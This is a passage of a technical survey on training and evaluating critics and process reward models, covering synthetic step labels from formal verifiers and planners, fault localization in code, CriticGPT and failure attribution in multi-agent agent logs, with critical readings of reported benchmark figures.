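If a program can label steps automatically, it can produce as much training data for PRMs as researchers want. They have tried at least three ways of doing this.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoVer, a method that uses mistakes models make on their own. A small language model gets a logic problem in symbols and a few examples of the required format. It writes a derivation, trying again if it breaks the format. Z3, an automatic solver, then checks whether each step follows from the premises that step cites. For example, a derivation might have the premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and A. If a step concludes C from B and "if A then B", Z3 marks it wrong. C does follow from the derivation's premises, but the step should have cited "if B then C".

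This produced 20,000 labelled logic steps. Another 20,000 came from formal proofs that the proof assistant Isabelle checked, all about grade-school word problems. Half of the steps in each part are wrong. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the data to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step.

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli use planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, written in a formal language called PDDL. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with fixed preconditions. At each state, their program picks several actions at random, including impossible ones, and scores each with the help of a planner that always finds an optimal plan:

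- 0 for an action whose preconditions do not hold, such as picking up a block that has another on top of it
- 0.25 for an action that makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 for an action after which the best plan has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 for a valid action that is not part of any optimal plan
- 1 for an action that belongs to an optimal plan

Templates turn each action into an English sentence. The program then takes an optimal action and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the goal. This produces 984,974 scored steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains.

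In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build a correct chain of reasoning by working backwards from a conclusion through rule templates, with a symbolic prover checking each step. They then corrupt one step in a way that fits its rule. For example, if exactly one of two statements must be true and the first is false, the corrupted step concludes that the second is false too. The program recomputes every later step from the corrupted result, so those steps are consistent with the error. For most error types, it discards the example if the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. A language model then translates both chains into English, using the same names and facts and avoiding words such as "mistake" that would reveal which chain is corrupted.

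In training, Chi and Wang label the corrupted step and everything after it as wrong, the strict convention that Pandit and colleagues also use.

### How well critics trained this way judge prose

These are F1 scores from Pisano and Navigli, before and after they added planning data to the training of four PRMs. The planning test set uses the same domains as the training data. The held-out domain, in which an agent must switch off lights in rooms whose doors break after one use, does not appear in that data.

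| Original training | Planning test set | Held-out domain | Logic problems in MR-Ben | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, synthetic mathematics labels | 44.0 → 92.1 | 17.3 → 90.3 | 19.0 → 24.0 | 73.5 → 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human mathematics labels | 54.6 → 90.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 | 22.4 → 27.6 | 60.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human mathematics labels | 50.2 → 94.5 | 63.7 → 79.1 | 22.4 → 28.1 | 46.9 → 49.3 |
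| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 2.9 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 89.6 | 0.6 → 15.6 | 30.4 → 44.0 |

The critics learned to judge planning steps very well, even in a domain they had not seen. On logic problems in ordinary prose, none of them scored above 28.1. Three of the four gained 5 to 6 points there, and the fourth gained 15 from a score near zero. The gains on ProcessBench follow the same pattern, and the strongest mathematics critic gained only 0.1 points. Except for that critic, the "after" versions also trained on twice as many examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from planning in particular. When Pisano and Navigli trained a critic on planning data alone, it did worse on most benchmarks than critics trained on natural-language reasoning.

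Kamoi and colleagues tested the PRM differently, by having it pick the best of seven solutions to a problem. Their training raised the average score on two sets of logic problems written in prose from 48.9 to 50.6 for Llama and from 54.2 to 56.6 for Qwen. With about 250 problems per set, these gains amount to a handful of problems. On academic questions outside mathematics, the Llama critic's score fell from 56.8 to 54.8, while the Qwen critic's rose from 58.0 to 60.4.

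### From symbolic traces back to mathematics

Chi and Wang also tested whether training on logic alone would help a critic find errors in mathematics. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B averaged an F1 of 4.1 before this training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 pairs of correct and corrupted traces, and 19.2 after 20,000 pairs.

The gain is encouraging, but 19.2 is still very low. The same base model reached 46.9 when Pisano and Navigli trained it on human mathematics labels. F1 is also easy to raise from near zero without getting better at finding errors. On the hardest ProcessBench problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located about a third of the errors but still scored close to zero because it rejected nearly every sound trace. If the untrained model here was similarly over-critical, accepting about 11% of the sound Omni-MATH traces instead of about 2% would explain its whole rise on that set, from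 4.1 to 16.0, even if it located no more errors. Chi and Wang do not report separate accuracies on faulty and sound traces, which would settle this. They also tested only one model and did not compare it with one trained on the same amount of other data.

Some of their other results need caution too. One table gives an accuracy of 0.720 for choosing the most common of eight answers, but 0.604 for an ideal selector that picks a correct answer whenever there is one. This is impossible, because the ideal selector can't do worse.

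The FoVer experiments support the same conclusion. Training made the critics better at telling sound steps from wrong ones in ProcessBench. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen. But half of their training data were proofs about mathematics problems. Kamoi and colleagues also trained Llama critics on each half separately and had them choose among seven solutions to grade-school problems. The critic trained only on logic scored 86.8, slightly below the untrained model's 87.6, while the one trained only on mathematical proofs scored 90.4. On a set of prose logic problems, the logic-trained critic scored 46.0, the proof-trained critic 44.0 and the untrained model 39.2.

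### Judging each step and finding the first error

Chi and Wang also tested five large models on 100 of their synthetic traces, each with seven to ten steps. Gemini-3.1 scored 0.941 for judging steps as valid or invalid and 0.825 for finding the first invalid step. On the same tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.866 and 0.575, and GPT-4o scored 0.479 and 0.160. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o suggests that the advantage of reasoning models extends to formal logic, although the two models differ in other ways.

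Gemini's 0.941 is most likely the share of individual steps it judged correctly, although Chi and Wang give no formula. If both scores come from the same labels, the 0.941 cannot be the share of traces in which Gemini labelled every step correctly. A critic that labels every step correctly has also found the first error, so that share could not be higher than the 0.825 for finding the first error. The 0.825 cannot be a share of exactly 100 traces, so it must come from a different number of traces or an average over runs.

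Chi and Wang's results do not support their conclusion that finding the first error is a separate and harder skill than judging steps. To find the first error, a critic has to judge that step and every step before it correctly. A critic that judged 94.1% of steps correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, would find the first error 83% of the time if the error was in the third step and 69% of the time if it was in the sixth. Gemini's score of 0.825 is about what one would expect from its accuracy on single steps.

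### Why exact labels may not be enough for prose

People leave most of their premises unstated. "Ana is Tom's mother, so she is older than he is" is a sound step, but a formal checker would reject it unless it was also given the premise that mothers are older than their children. Kamoi and colleagues warn that training on labels from such checkers may make critics too strict about harmless shortcuts. Their trained critic lowered its score for a sound step from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

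The labels also depend on what researchers count as an error. Chi and Wang mark a step as wrong if it only repeats something already proved, which most readers would call clumsy but not false. Planning scores penalize legal moves that waste time, though an argument that takes a detour can still be sound. The range of errors is also narrow. More than half of the planted errors in Chi and Wang's training data confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of", and they acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

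In formal logic, the critic also has to ignore what the sentences mean. One of Chi and Wang's characters, London, grows up in a foggy coastal town in the background story, yet a step in the correct trace concludes that London's childhood "was spent far from any coastline". The step is correctly labeled valid because it follows from the rules the program made up. But a critic that learns to follow the rules regardless of meaning is poorly prepared for a biology trace, where the first error may be a false statement about insulin.

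Some evidence suggests that useful skills carry over. Kamoi and colleagues describe a scheduling problem written in prose where their trained critic gave a wrong step a score of 0.06, while the untrained model gave it 0.94. Pisano and Navigli read through 100 examples and found that critics trained on planning data were better at detecting invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. They suggest that checking an action's preconditions trains a critic to check whether a step is allowed at all. This is plausible but rests on their own reading of a small sample.

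So far, these experiments have mostly trained critics of seven or eight billion parameters that do not reason at length before scoring a step. Stronger models may gain less. When Kamoi and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-4B on their data, its average over five benchmarks rose only from 86.5 to 87.2. Pisano and Navigli suggest translating ordinary problems into PDDL automatically, which would let a planner label steps in a much wider range of material, though the labels would be only as reliable as the translation.

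## Faulty lines and faulty reasoning steps in code

When a language model writes a program that does not work, the faulty step can be a wrong line in the program or a wrong step in the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a shop charges €4 to post a parcel of up to 10 kg. Above that, it adds €1 for every 2 kg or part of 2 kg, so an 11 kg parcel costs €5. A model turns this rule into a program:

- Step 0. Every parcel costs at least €4.
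- Step 1. Above 10 kg, the number of extra euros is the extra weight divided by 2, rounded up.
- Step 2. The Python operator // divides and rounds up.
- Step 3. This gives the program below.

```
1  def postage(weight):
2      cost = 4
3      if weight > 10:
4          cost = cost + (weight - 10) // 2
5      return cost
```

The operator actually rounds down, so the first wrong reasoning step is step 2 and the wrong line is line 4. Here the wrong step corresponds to the wrong line, but this isn't always the case. A model can reason correctly and then mistype a line, or it can make a false claim, drop it later and still produce a correct program. Running the program can expose a wrong line, but not a false claim that didn't affect the code.

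The idea of an earliest error also fits programs less well, because a developer can often fix the same bug in more than one place. For example, inserting a line just before line 4 that adds 1 to the weight would correct the postage program without changing line 4. To settle on one answer, researchers usually use the lines or files that an actual fix changed.

### How tests narrow down the place

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the correct result. For an 11 kg parcel, the postage program returns 4 instead of 5. This failure proves that the program has a bug, but lines 2 to 5 all ran, and any of them could be responsible. Developers also use test results as labels for training models. These labels apply to the whole program, so they don't show which line is wrong either.

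To narrow the search, software engineers run many tests and record which lines each test runs. As Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, explain, a line becomes more suspicious the more failing tests run it, and passing tests count as evidence too. Several formulas turn these records into a score for each line. A widely used one is Ochiai:

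score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. The score is 0 for a line that no failing test runs, and 1 for a line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs.

Suppose six of ten tests use parcels of 10 kg or less, and the other four use parcels of 11, 12, 13 and 14 kg. The 11 kg and 13 kg tests fail. The 12 kg and 14 kg tests also run the faulty line, but pass because there is nothing to round.

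| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 / √(2 × 10) = 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 / √(2 × 4) = 0.71 |

Line 4 correctly ranks first because the six tests with light parcels run the other lines without failing. With only the four heavy parcels, every line would score 0.71, so the tests would not narrow the search.

### What incomplete tests miss

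If all the heavy parcels in the tests had even weights, every test would pass despite the bug. The formula needs at least one failing test to work.

Wrong conditions can be hard to locate even when some tests fail. Suppose the rounding in line 4 is right, but line 3 checks "weight > 12" instead of "weight > 10". Of the same ten tests, those for the 11 kg and 12 kg parcels now fail, because the program charges €4 for each instead of €5. Neither test runs line 4, so it scores 0. Line 3 scores 0.45, the same as lines 2 and 5, so the scores rule out line 4 but don't show which of the other three is faulty.

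*SemLoc* (2026) measured how often this happens. On two kinds of bug that involve a wrong condition, rankings based on test coverage put the faulty line first in at most 5.7% and 1.2% of cases. A language model simply prompted to find the bug ranked the faulty line first in only 21.9% and 24.5%. On QuixBugs, a set of short textbook algorithms with one bug each, Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in 24.2% of cases and the prompted model in 71.0%.

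SemLoc combines a language model's reasoning with checks on the running program. It ranked the faulty line first in 81.4% of the programs in another test set, far more often than the directly prompted model. However, it did not do significantly better than a language model that received the same inputs, so the extra information probably matters more than the way SemLoc organizes it. On QuixBugs, a verification step confirmed 64.9% of SemLoc's first choices. Of the confirmed choices, 91.1% were right, compared with 74.2% of all its first choices. Running code can therefore help check a suspected location even when it cannot identify one.

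In the language Dafny, the programmer states what the program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that it does so for every input, including those that tests would miss. But a failed proof does not necessarily point to the faulty line. On 500 Dafny programs, *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) reports that a method built on the verifier's output ranked the faulty line first in 43% of cases. A general-purpose language model did so in 58%, although the researchers deliberately put little effort into optimizing it. The verifier-based method was more consistent further down the ranking, which matters to a developer willing to check several lines.

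### Critics that read long reasoning about programs

Tests and verifiers can't label the reasoning behind a program, so people have to read it. He and colleagues included 373 programming traces in their benchmark of long reasoning traces, which also covers mathematics and science. The problems came from contest sites such as Codeforces and from collections of practical coding tasks. To find traces that were likely to contain errors, the team ran the programs in a sandbox and had a language model use the results to judge whether each answer was right. Annotators, including 18 people with master's degrees in computer science, then marked the faulty sections.

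In a sample of the programming traces, programming errors such as broken syntax or the wrong data type made up 11.8% of errors. Flawed reasoning made up 21.5%, formal errors such as wrong symbols or bad formatting 16.7%, and misunderstandings of the problem 12.6%.

These are the F1 scores of some of the critics, measured over all faulty sections rather than on the first-error task:

| Critic | Kind | Mathematics | Programming |
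|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | ordinary model | 37.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary model | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | reasoning model | 22.2 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary model | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | 24.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, mathematics | 29.6 | 23.8 |

Of the 17 prompted models, 16 scored higher on programming than on mathematics, but the two best PRMs, both trained on mathematics, scored lower on programming.

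The five reasoning models among the prompted critics averaged 24.2 on programming, while the 12 ordinary models averaged 32.4. The gap on mathematics was almost the same, at 17.1 against 25.6, so the reasoning models' weakness was not specific to code. The closest to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model. R1 scored 1.6 points higher on programming and 2.9 points lower on mathematics. Neither comparison shows a gain on mathematics, so the share of it that carries over to code can't be calculated.

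He and colleagues also examined why the weaker critics failed. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output often answered the original question instead of judging the solution, which Phan and colleagues later had to discourage in their own prompts. o1-preview tended to assume that a trace was correct without examining it closely. Because the team had selected traces that were likely to be wrong, accepting a trace was rarely right. The low scores therefore partly reflect how these models responded to the task, and may understate their ability to find errors.

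All of these critics are from early 2025 or earlier. Thinking mode helped all seven of Sun and colleagues' models on computer science questions, but those traces are much shorter, so this result doesn't show how a current model would judge a long trace about a program.

### Lines of code as steps

The coding part of *MR-Ben*, from 2024, has 238 items and treats each line of a program as a step. The programs, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium, average 32.5 lines, and the first error falls on average at line 14. The benchmark's score combines whether the critic correctly judges the solution right or wrong, finds the first faulty line, and explains the error correctly.

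o1-preview outscored GPT-4o by 8.6 points on coding (65.1 to 56.5) and by 27.2 points on mathematics (69.8 to 42.6), so its lead on coding was about a third as large. When the prompt included one worked example, the leads were 15.4 points on coding and 29.0 on mathematics, or about half as large on coding. o1-mini scored 26 points more than GPT-4o on mathematics but, without the example, 1.4 points less on coding.

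These figures suggest that less than half of the advantage on mathematics carried over to code, but the evidence is weak. The comparison uses different models, the coding set is small, and a single example in the prompt changed the ratio a lot. GPT-4o was also already much better at coding than at mathematics, so there was less room for improvement.

Training on code did not make a model good at judging code. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a model specialized for programming, scored 8.4 on the coding items, while Phi-3, a general model with about a ninth as many parameters, scored 9.1.

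### Locating real bugs with and without long reasoning

Fault-localization studies usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of bugs for which the method's first choice is right. Every program in such a study has a bug, so this measure doesn't penalize a critic that would also report bugs in correct programs. It therefore corresponds to accuracy on flawed traces in the first-error task, not to F1.

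No study appears to have switched thinking mode on and off in one model to find faulty lines in real programs. The nearest comparison, in *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), looks for faulty files instead. It uses SWE-bench, a collection of issues that users reported on GitHub and the changes that resolved them. The model gets the report and a copy of the project's code. It can open files, search the code, list the files and follow the links between modules for up to 20 turns, but it cannot run tests. The score is recall, the average share of the files changed by the real fix that appear in the model's top prediction.

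Alibaba publishes Qwen3-30B in a Thinking version and an Instruct version that answers without long reasoning. The Thinking version reached 75.1% recall and the Instruct version only 10.2%. Most of this gap comes from the Instruct version's failure to complete the procedure, as 87% of its runs ended without a valid answer. If those runs counted as zero, the remaining 13% must have averaged about 78%, similar to the Thinking version. The completed runs may have involved easier issues, so this doesn't show that the two versions are equally good at finding bugs. Tamoyan and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning is critical for keeping to a task over many turns.

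By contrast, the DeepSeek reasoning model R1 scored lower than the ordinary model V3, 73.6% against 79.5%. R1 explored less, and in 10% of cases it named a location without opening or searching any file. Tamoyan and colleagues suspect the cause is that R1 has no separate marker for its instructions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of long reasoning on the ability to recognize a bug.

Models often recognize where a familiar project handles a certain kind of error, which further complicates the results. Tamoyan and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B bug reports with every file name removed, and no tools or list of files. It still reached 57.9% recall, with 85.3% on the widely used library scikit-learn and 33.3% on the less common pylint and seaborn. With the tools restored and only the file names hidden, it reached 80.0%, close to its normal 81.3%. Models would not have this prior knowledge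 of a company's private code.

Finding the right file also does not mean finding all the right lines. In the same study, the line ranges the system identified covered only about 41% of the code the actual fixes changed.

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared how well reasoning and ordinary models find faulty lines in programs by beginners. They took 503 programs from each of three collections of submissions to online programming platforms, in C, C++ and Java. One collection came from a university's internal network, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. The team built that collection by pairing faulty programs with correct versions that differed in one line, so it is clear which line is faulty.

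OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently did better than smaller models and traditional methods. The traditional methods, which had 34 to 43 tests per program on average, included the coverage-based approach and a related one that makes small changes to the program and checks how the test results change. The reasoning models also depended much less on careful prompts than GPT-4 did. But the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 also beat most of the other models, and o1 sometimes did worse than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Xu and colleagues add that some models explain so much that they obscure the actual fault. Their results favour the best reasoning models, but the models differ in too many other ways to credit the reasoning alone.

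Faults are harder to locate in real software projects than in short exercises. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested four models on source code alone. All four did substantially worse on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, than on HumanEval-Java, a set of short exercises. All four improved when they also received a bug report. A user's description of the symptom gives a critic some of the information that a failing test would.

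How a strong model reasons can still matter on such projects. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 bugs from Defects4J, comparing a standard prompt with one that asks for more structured, "semi-formal" reasoning. The strict measure counts a success only if the model's five best guesses include every place that the fix changed. By that measure, the structured prompt added 8 percentage points when the model received all the code at once and 12 points when it explored the files itself, gains of only about four and six bugs. On a larger sample, with 90 usable bugs, the gain was 5 points.

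In the best condition, the model found every changed place for 72.1% of the bugs and at least one of them for 88.4%. This distinction doesn't arise in the first-error task, where the answer is a single step.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI researchers trained to critique code without relying on tests or known final answers. CriticGPT writes comments on code, mostly Python, and attaches each comment to the passage it criticizes.

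To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to spot, they checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily see which ones had caught the bug because they knew what it was. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

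The planted bugs were important for training the critics. Contractors agreed with each other less often when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with models' own mistakes, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases.

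CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and made petty complaints far more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would be best for training other models. People who used CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they made fewer false claims than the model did.

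The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters judged such answers similarly poor only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was therefore useful well outside its training material, but about three quarters of its objections did not reveal a serious problem.

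McAleese and colleagues point out that planted bugs differ from the ones models make on their own, and suggest training models to insert more natural bugs. They also tested only short pieces of code and did not study bugs that spread over many lines.

In later work, Chi and Wang used a program to plant errors without human labour, though the errors are still artificial, and Tamoyan and colleagues moved from short snippets to whole projects. Tamoyan and colleagues' system gives a location for the bug and writes a diagnosis with the likely cause and a suggested fix, which other models then use to repair the bug. Across ten combinations of repair model and software, these diagnoses raised the share of resolved issues by 4.4 percentage points on average.

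False alarms still do harm. Tamoyan and colleagues had GPT-5.2, with access to the real fix, grade 499 of these diagnoses. In one of the ten combinations, good diagnoses raised the share of resolved issues from 74.8% to 80.4%, while poor ones lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%. Because the real fix isn't available in practice, they also tried a verifier that is given only the bug report and five extra attempts at the same bug. Of the diagnoses it accepted, 79% were good, and it accepted 70% of the good ones.

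Coding agents can find the right part of the code and still fail to fix the problem. *Coherence Collapse*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, focuses on these failures.

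## Finding the step that made an agent fail

When an agent fails at a task, it leaves a log of its actions, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the messages it exchanged with other agents. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failure. Most research on it concerns multi-agent systems, in which agents with separate roles, such as planner, web searcher and checker, take turns on one task.

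The step that made an agent fail may not be its first mistake. A false line in a proof is an error whatever comes after it, but an agent can open the wrong web page, notice and go back without affecting the result. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAJDEBUG* that failed runs often contain several errors. The agents repair some of them, others do no harm, and only some lead to the failure. A critic that always returned the earliest error would therefore often be wrong. A run can also fail without any false statement, for example because a planner keeps sending the searcher to the same unhelpful site until time runs out.

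As in studies of buggy programs, the benchmarks below contain only failures, so a critic never has to recognize a sound run. Researchers report step accuracy, the share of runs for which the critic names the exact labelled step, and agent accuracy, the share for which it names the right agent.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When and a definition that later benchmarks adopted. Take a failed run, replace a mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps change in response. If the altered run succeeds, the mistake was decisive. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, so the decisive error step is the earliest:

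t* = the smallest t for which the run fails as it stands but succeeds once step t is corrected

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails

The definitions can give different answers when a system includes an agent whose job is to catch mistakes. Suppose someone asks a team of agents when to leave home on Sunday for the last ferry to an island. It leaves at 20:15 on weekdays and 18:40 on Sundays. The drive takes 50 minutes, and check-in closes 20 minutes before departure.

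- Step 0. The planner asks the searcher for the departure time and tells the checker to compare it with the timetable.
- Step 1. The searcher reads the weekday row and reports 20:15.
- Step 2. The calculator subtracts 70 minutes and gets 19:05.
- Step 3. The checker approves the plan without opening the timetable.
- Step 4. The writer tells the user to leave by 19:05.

The right answer is 17:30, and the user misses the ferry.

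| Step | Would correcting it rescue the run? | Is failure inevitable after it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, the calculator would get 17:30 | No, the checker can still catch the mistake |
| 2 | Not a mistake, the subtraction is right | No, for the same reason |
| 3 | Yes, the checker would send the plan back | Yes, nobody else has the job of checking |
| 4 | Not a mistake, the writer passes on the result | Yes |

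Steps 1 and 3 are both decisive by the Who&When definition, which selects step 1 because it comes earlier. The TraceElephant definition selects step 3. If the team had no checker, both definitions would select step 1. Both choices are reasonable, since a developer could fix the system by improving either the searcher or the checker. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a verifier fails to catch a fact that another agent made up.

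Both definitions are hard to apply literally. Zhang and colleagues let the actions after the corrected step change "to ensure correctness". If this allows every later mistake to disappear too, correcting any mistake makes the run succeed, and the decisive step is simply the first mistake, even a harmless one. Under a strict reading of TraceElephant's definition, failure would rarely be inevitable before the last step. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so there is nearly always some small chance of a lucky recovery, such as the writer looking at the timetable unprompted. In practice, Chen and colleagues blame the step at which an agent responsible for catching the mistake misses it.

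The failing step can also be defined as the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the "origin" and compares it with the labels of 88 Who&When runs. An origin at or before the labelled step is consistent with both definitions, so only a later one counts as a real disagreement.

### How people labelled the runs

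Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of these systems, each a team of agents built for a single question, and each contributed one run of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical tasks that require tools such as a web browser. Below, "short runs" are those from the CaptainAgent systems and "long runs" are those from Magentic-One.

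Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs, spending 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. When an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those cases until all three agreed. Then each reviewed another's labels.

The annotators' instructions do not quite match the formal definition. Annotators first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then looked for the step among that agent's actions. In the ferry example, an annotator who considered the checker's negligence worse than the searcher's misreading would label step 3, although the formula gives step 1. Annotators had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

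They also judged what a correction would have changed by reading the logs, without running the corrected system. *AgenTracer* automates the labelling by replaying failed runs with changes, which comes closer to the definition. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that fully automatic labels are reliable for such complex logs.

### Three ways of asking a model

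Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a critic. It can receive the whole log at once and name the agent and step responsible for the failure. It can read the log step by step and stop at the first step it judges to be a mistake. Or it can repeatedly halve the log, keeping the half it judges to contain the mistake, until one step remains.

These are the step accuracies of GPT-4o, in percent, with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt:

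| Method | Short runs, answer shown | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer shown | Long runs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

On short runs, GPT-4o was worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure when it saw the whole log at once, and with every method when it wasn't given the task's correct answer. On long runs, it found the step in two to five cases. It identified the responsible agent much more often. Given the whole log and the correct answer, it named the right agent about 55% of the time on both short and long runs, compared with 29% and 12% for random guessing.

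On long runs, the method that read the whole log at once chose a step within five of the labeled one in 43.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the method that read step by step. This five-step margin is generous, since an eleven-step window covers most or all of a short log. Accuracy fell as logs grew, and all three methods scored close to zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods by having GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent, then go through only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on long runs to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. A developer who only wants to know which part of the system usually fails doesn't need a method that is accurate on individual runs. All the methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure in Magentic-One, even though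 they were usually wrong about individual runs.

### Reasoning models on the long runs

The same study compared GPT-4o with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the long runs. When the models saw the whole log at once, step accuracy was 4.39% for GPT-4o, 10.34% for o1 and 3.45% for R1. When they read it step by step, accuracy was 7.90%, 13.79% and 6.90%, respectively.

These percentages come from very few runs. When shown the whole log, o1 found the labelled step in six of 58 runs, R1 in two, and GPT-4o in two or three, depending on whether it saw the correct answer. That puts o1 ahead of GPT-4o by three or four runs, but with the whole log it named the right agent less often, 41.4% against 54.3%. The researchers changed the prompt slightly for o1 because OpenAI's system flagged the original as violating its usage rules.

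On Olympiad problems, o1-mini had a large lead over GPT-4o, but almost none of it appears in these agent logs. No model was tested on these logs with thinking mode both on and off, so we can't calculate a retained gain like the one for LSR-Ben.

### Newer models on the same runs

*AgenTracer* described the accuracy of leading reasoning models on this kind of task as generally below 10%. In October 2026, a team from the University of Virginia and Nokia retested Who&When with much newer models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these accuracies, in percent, for two models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic:

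| Critic | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The best step accuracy is 52.4% on short runs and 39.3% on long ones. The most comparable earlier figures are 15.3% and 8.8%, which GPT-4o scored when it read step by step without the answer. The prompts appear to match, because the small open models that Zheng and colleagues list beside these five have the same scores as in the paper's step-by-step results.

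The paper does not give the size of its test sets, but its percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of Who&When. If so, Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the long runs, and Opus 5 and Terra in 10 each, a difference too small to rank the three models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's 39.3% is about 24% to 58%. Even the lower end is well above GPT-4o's result, so the improvement since 2025 is almost certainly real.

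How much of the improvement comes from reasoning is unknown, since the new models differ from GPT-4o in nearly every respect. The team accessed the new models through a software kit from Cursor, a coding assistant company, and Cursor's built-in instructions may have affected the results. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models could have seen its labels in training.

Zheng and colleagues interpret their results more pessimistically, writing that the closed models only modestly outperform much smaller open ones on long runs. In their table, the small models score between 0% and 10.7% on those runs, while the five large ones score between 25% and 39.3%.

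The decisive step in a long run is still hard to find on a larger sample. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with human labels, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the decisive one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 13.2% of these runs with the best of five existing methods. With a new method that reorganizes the log before the model reads it, it found the step in 24.1%. It named the responsible role in 51.1%.

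### What small models encode but do not answer

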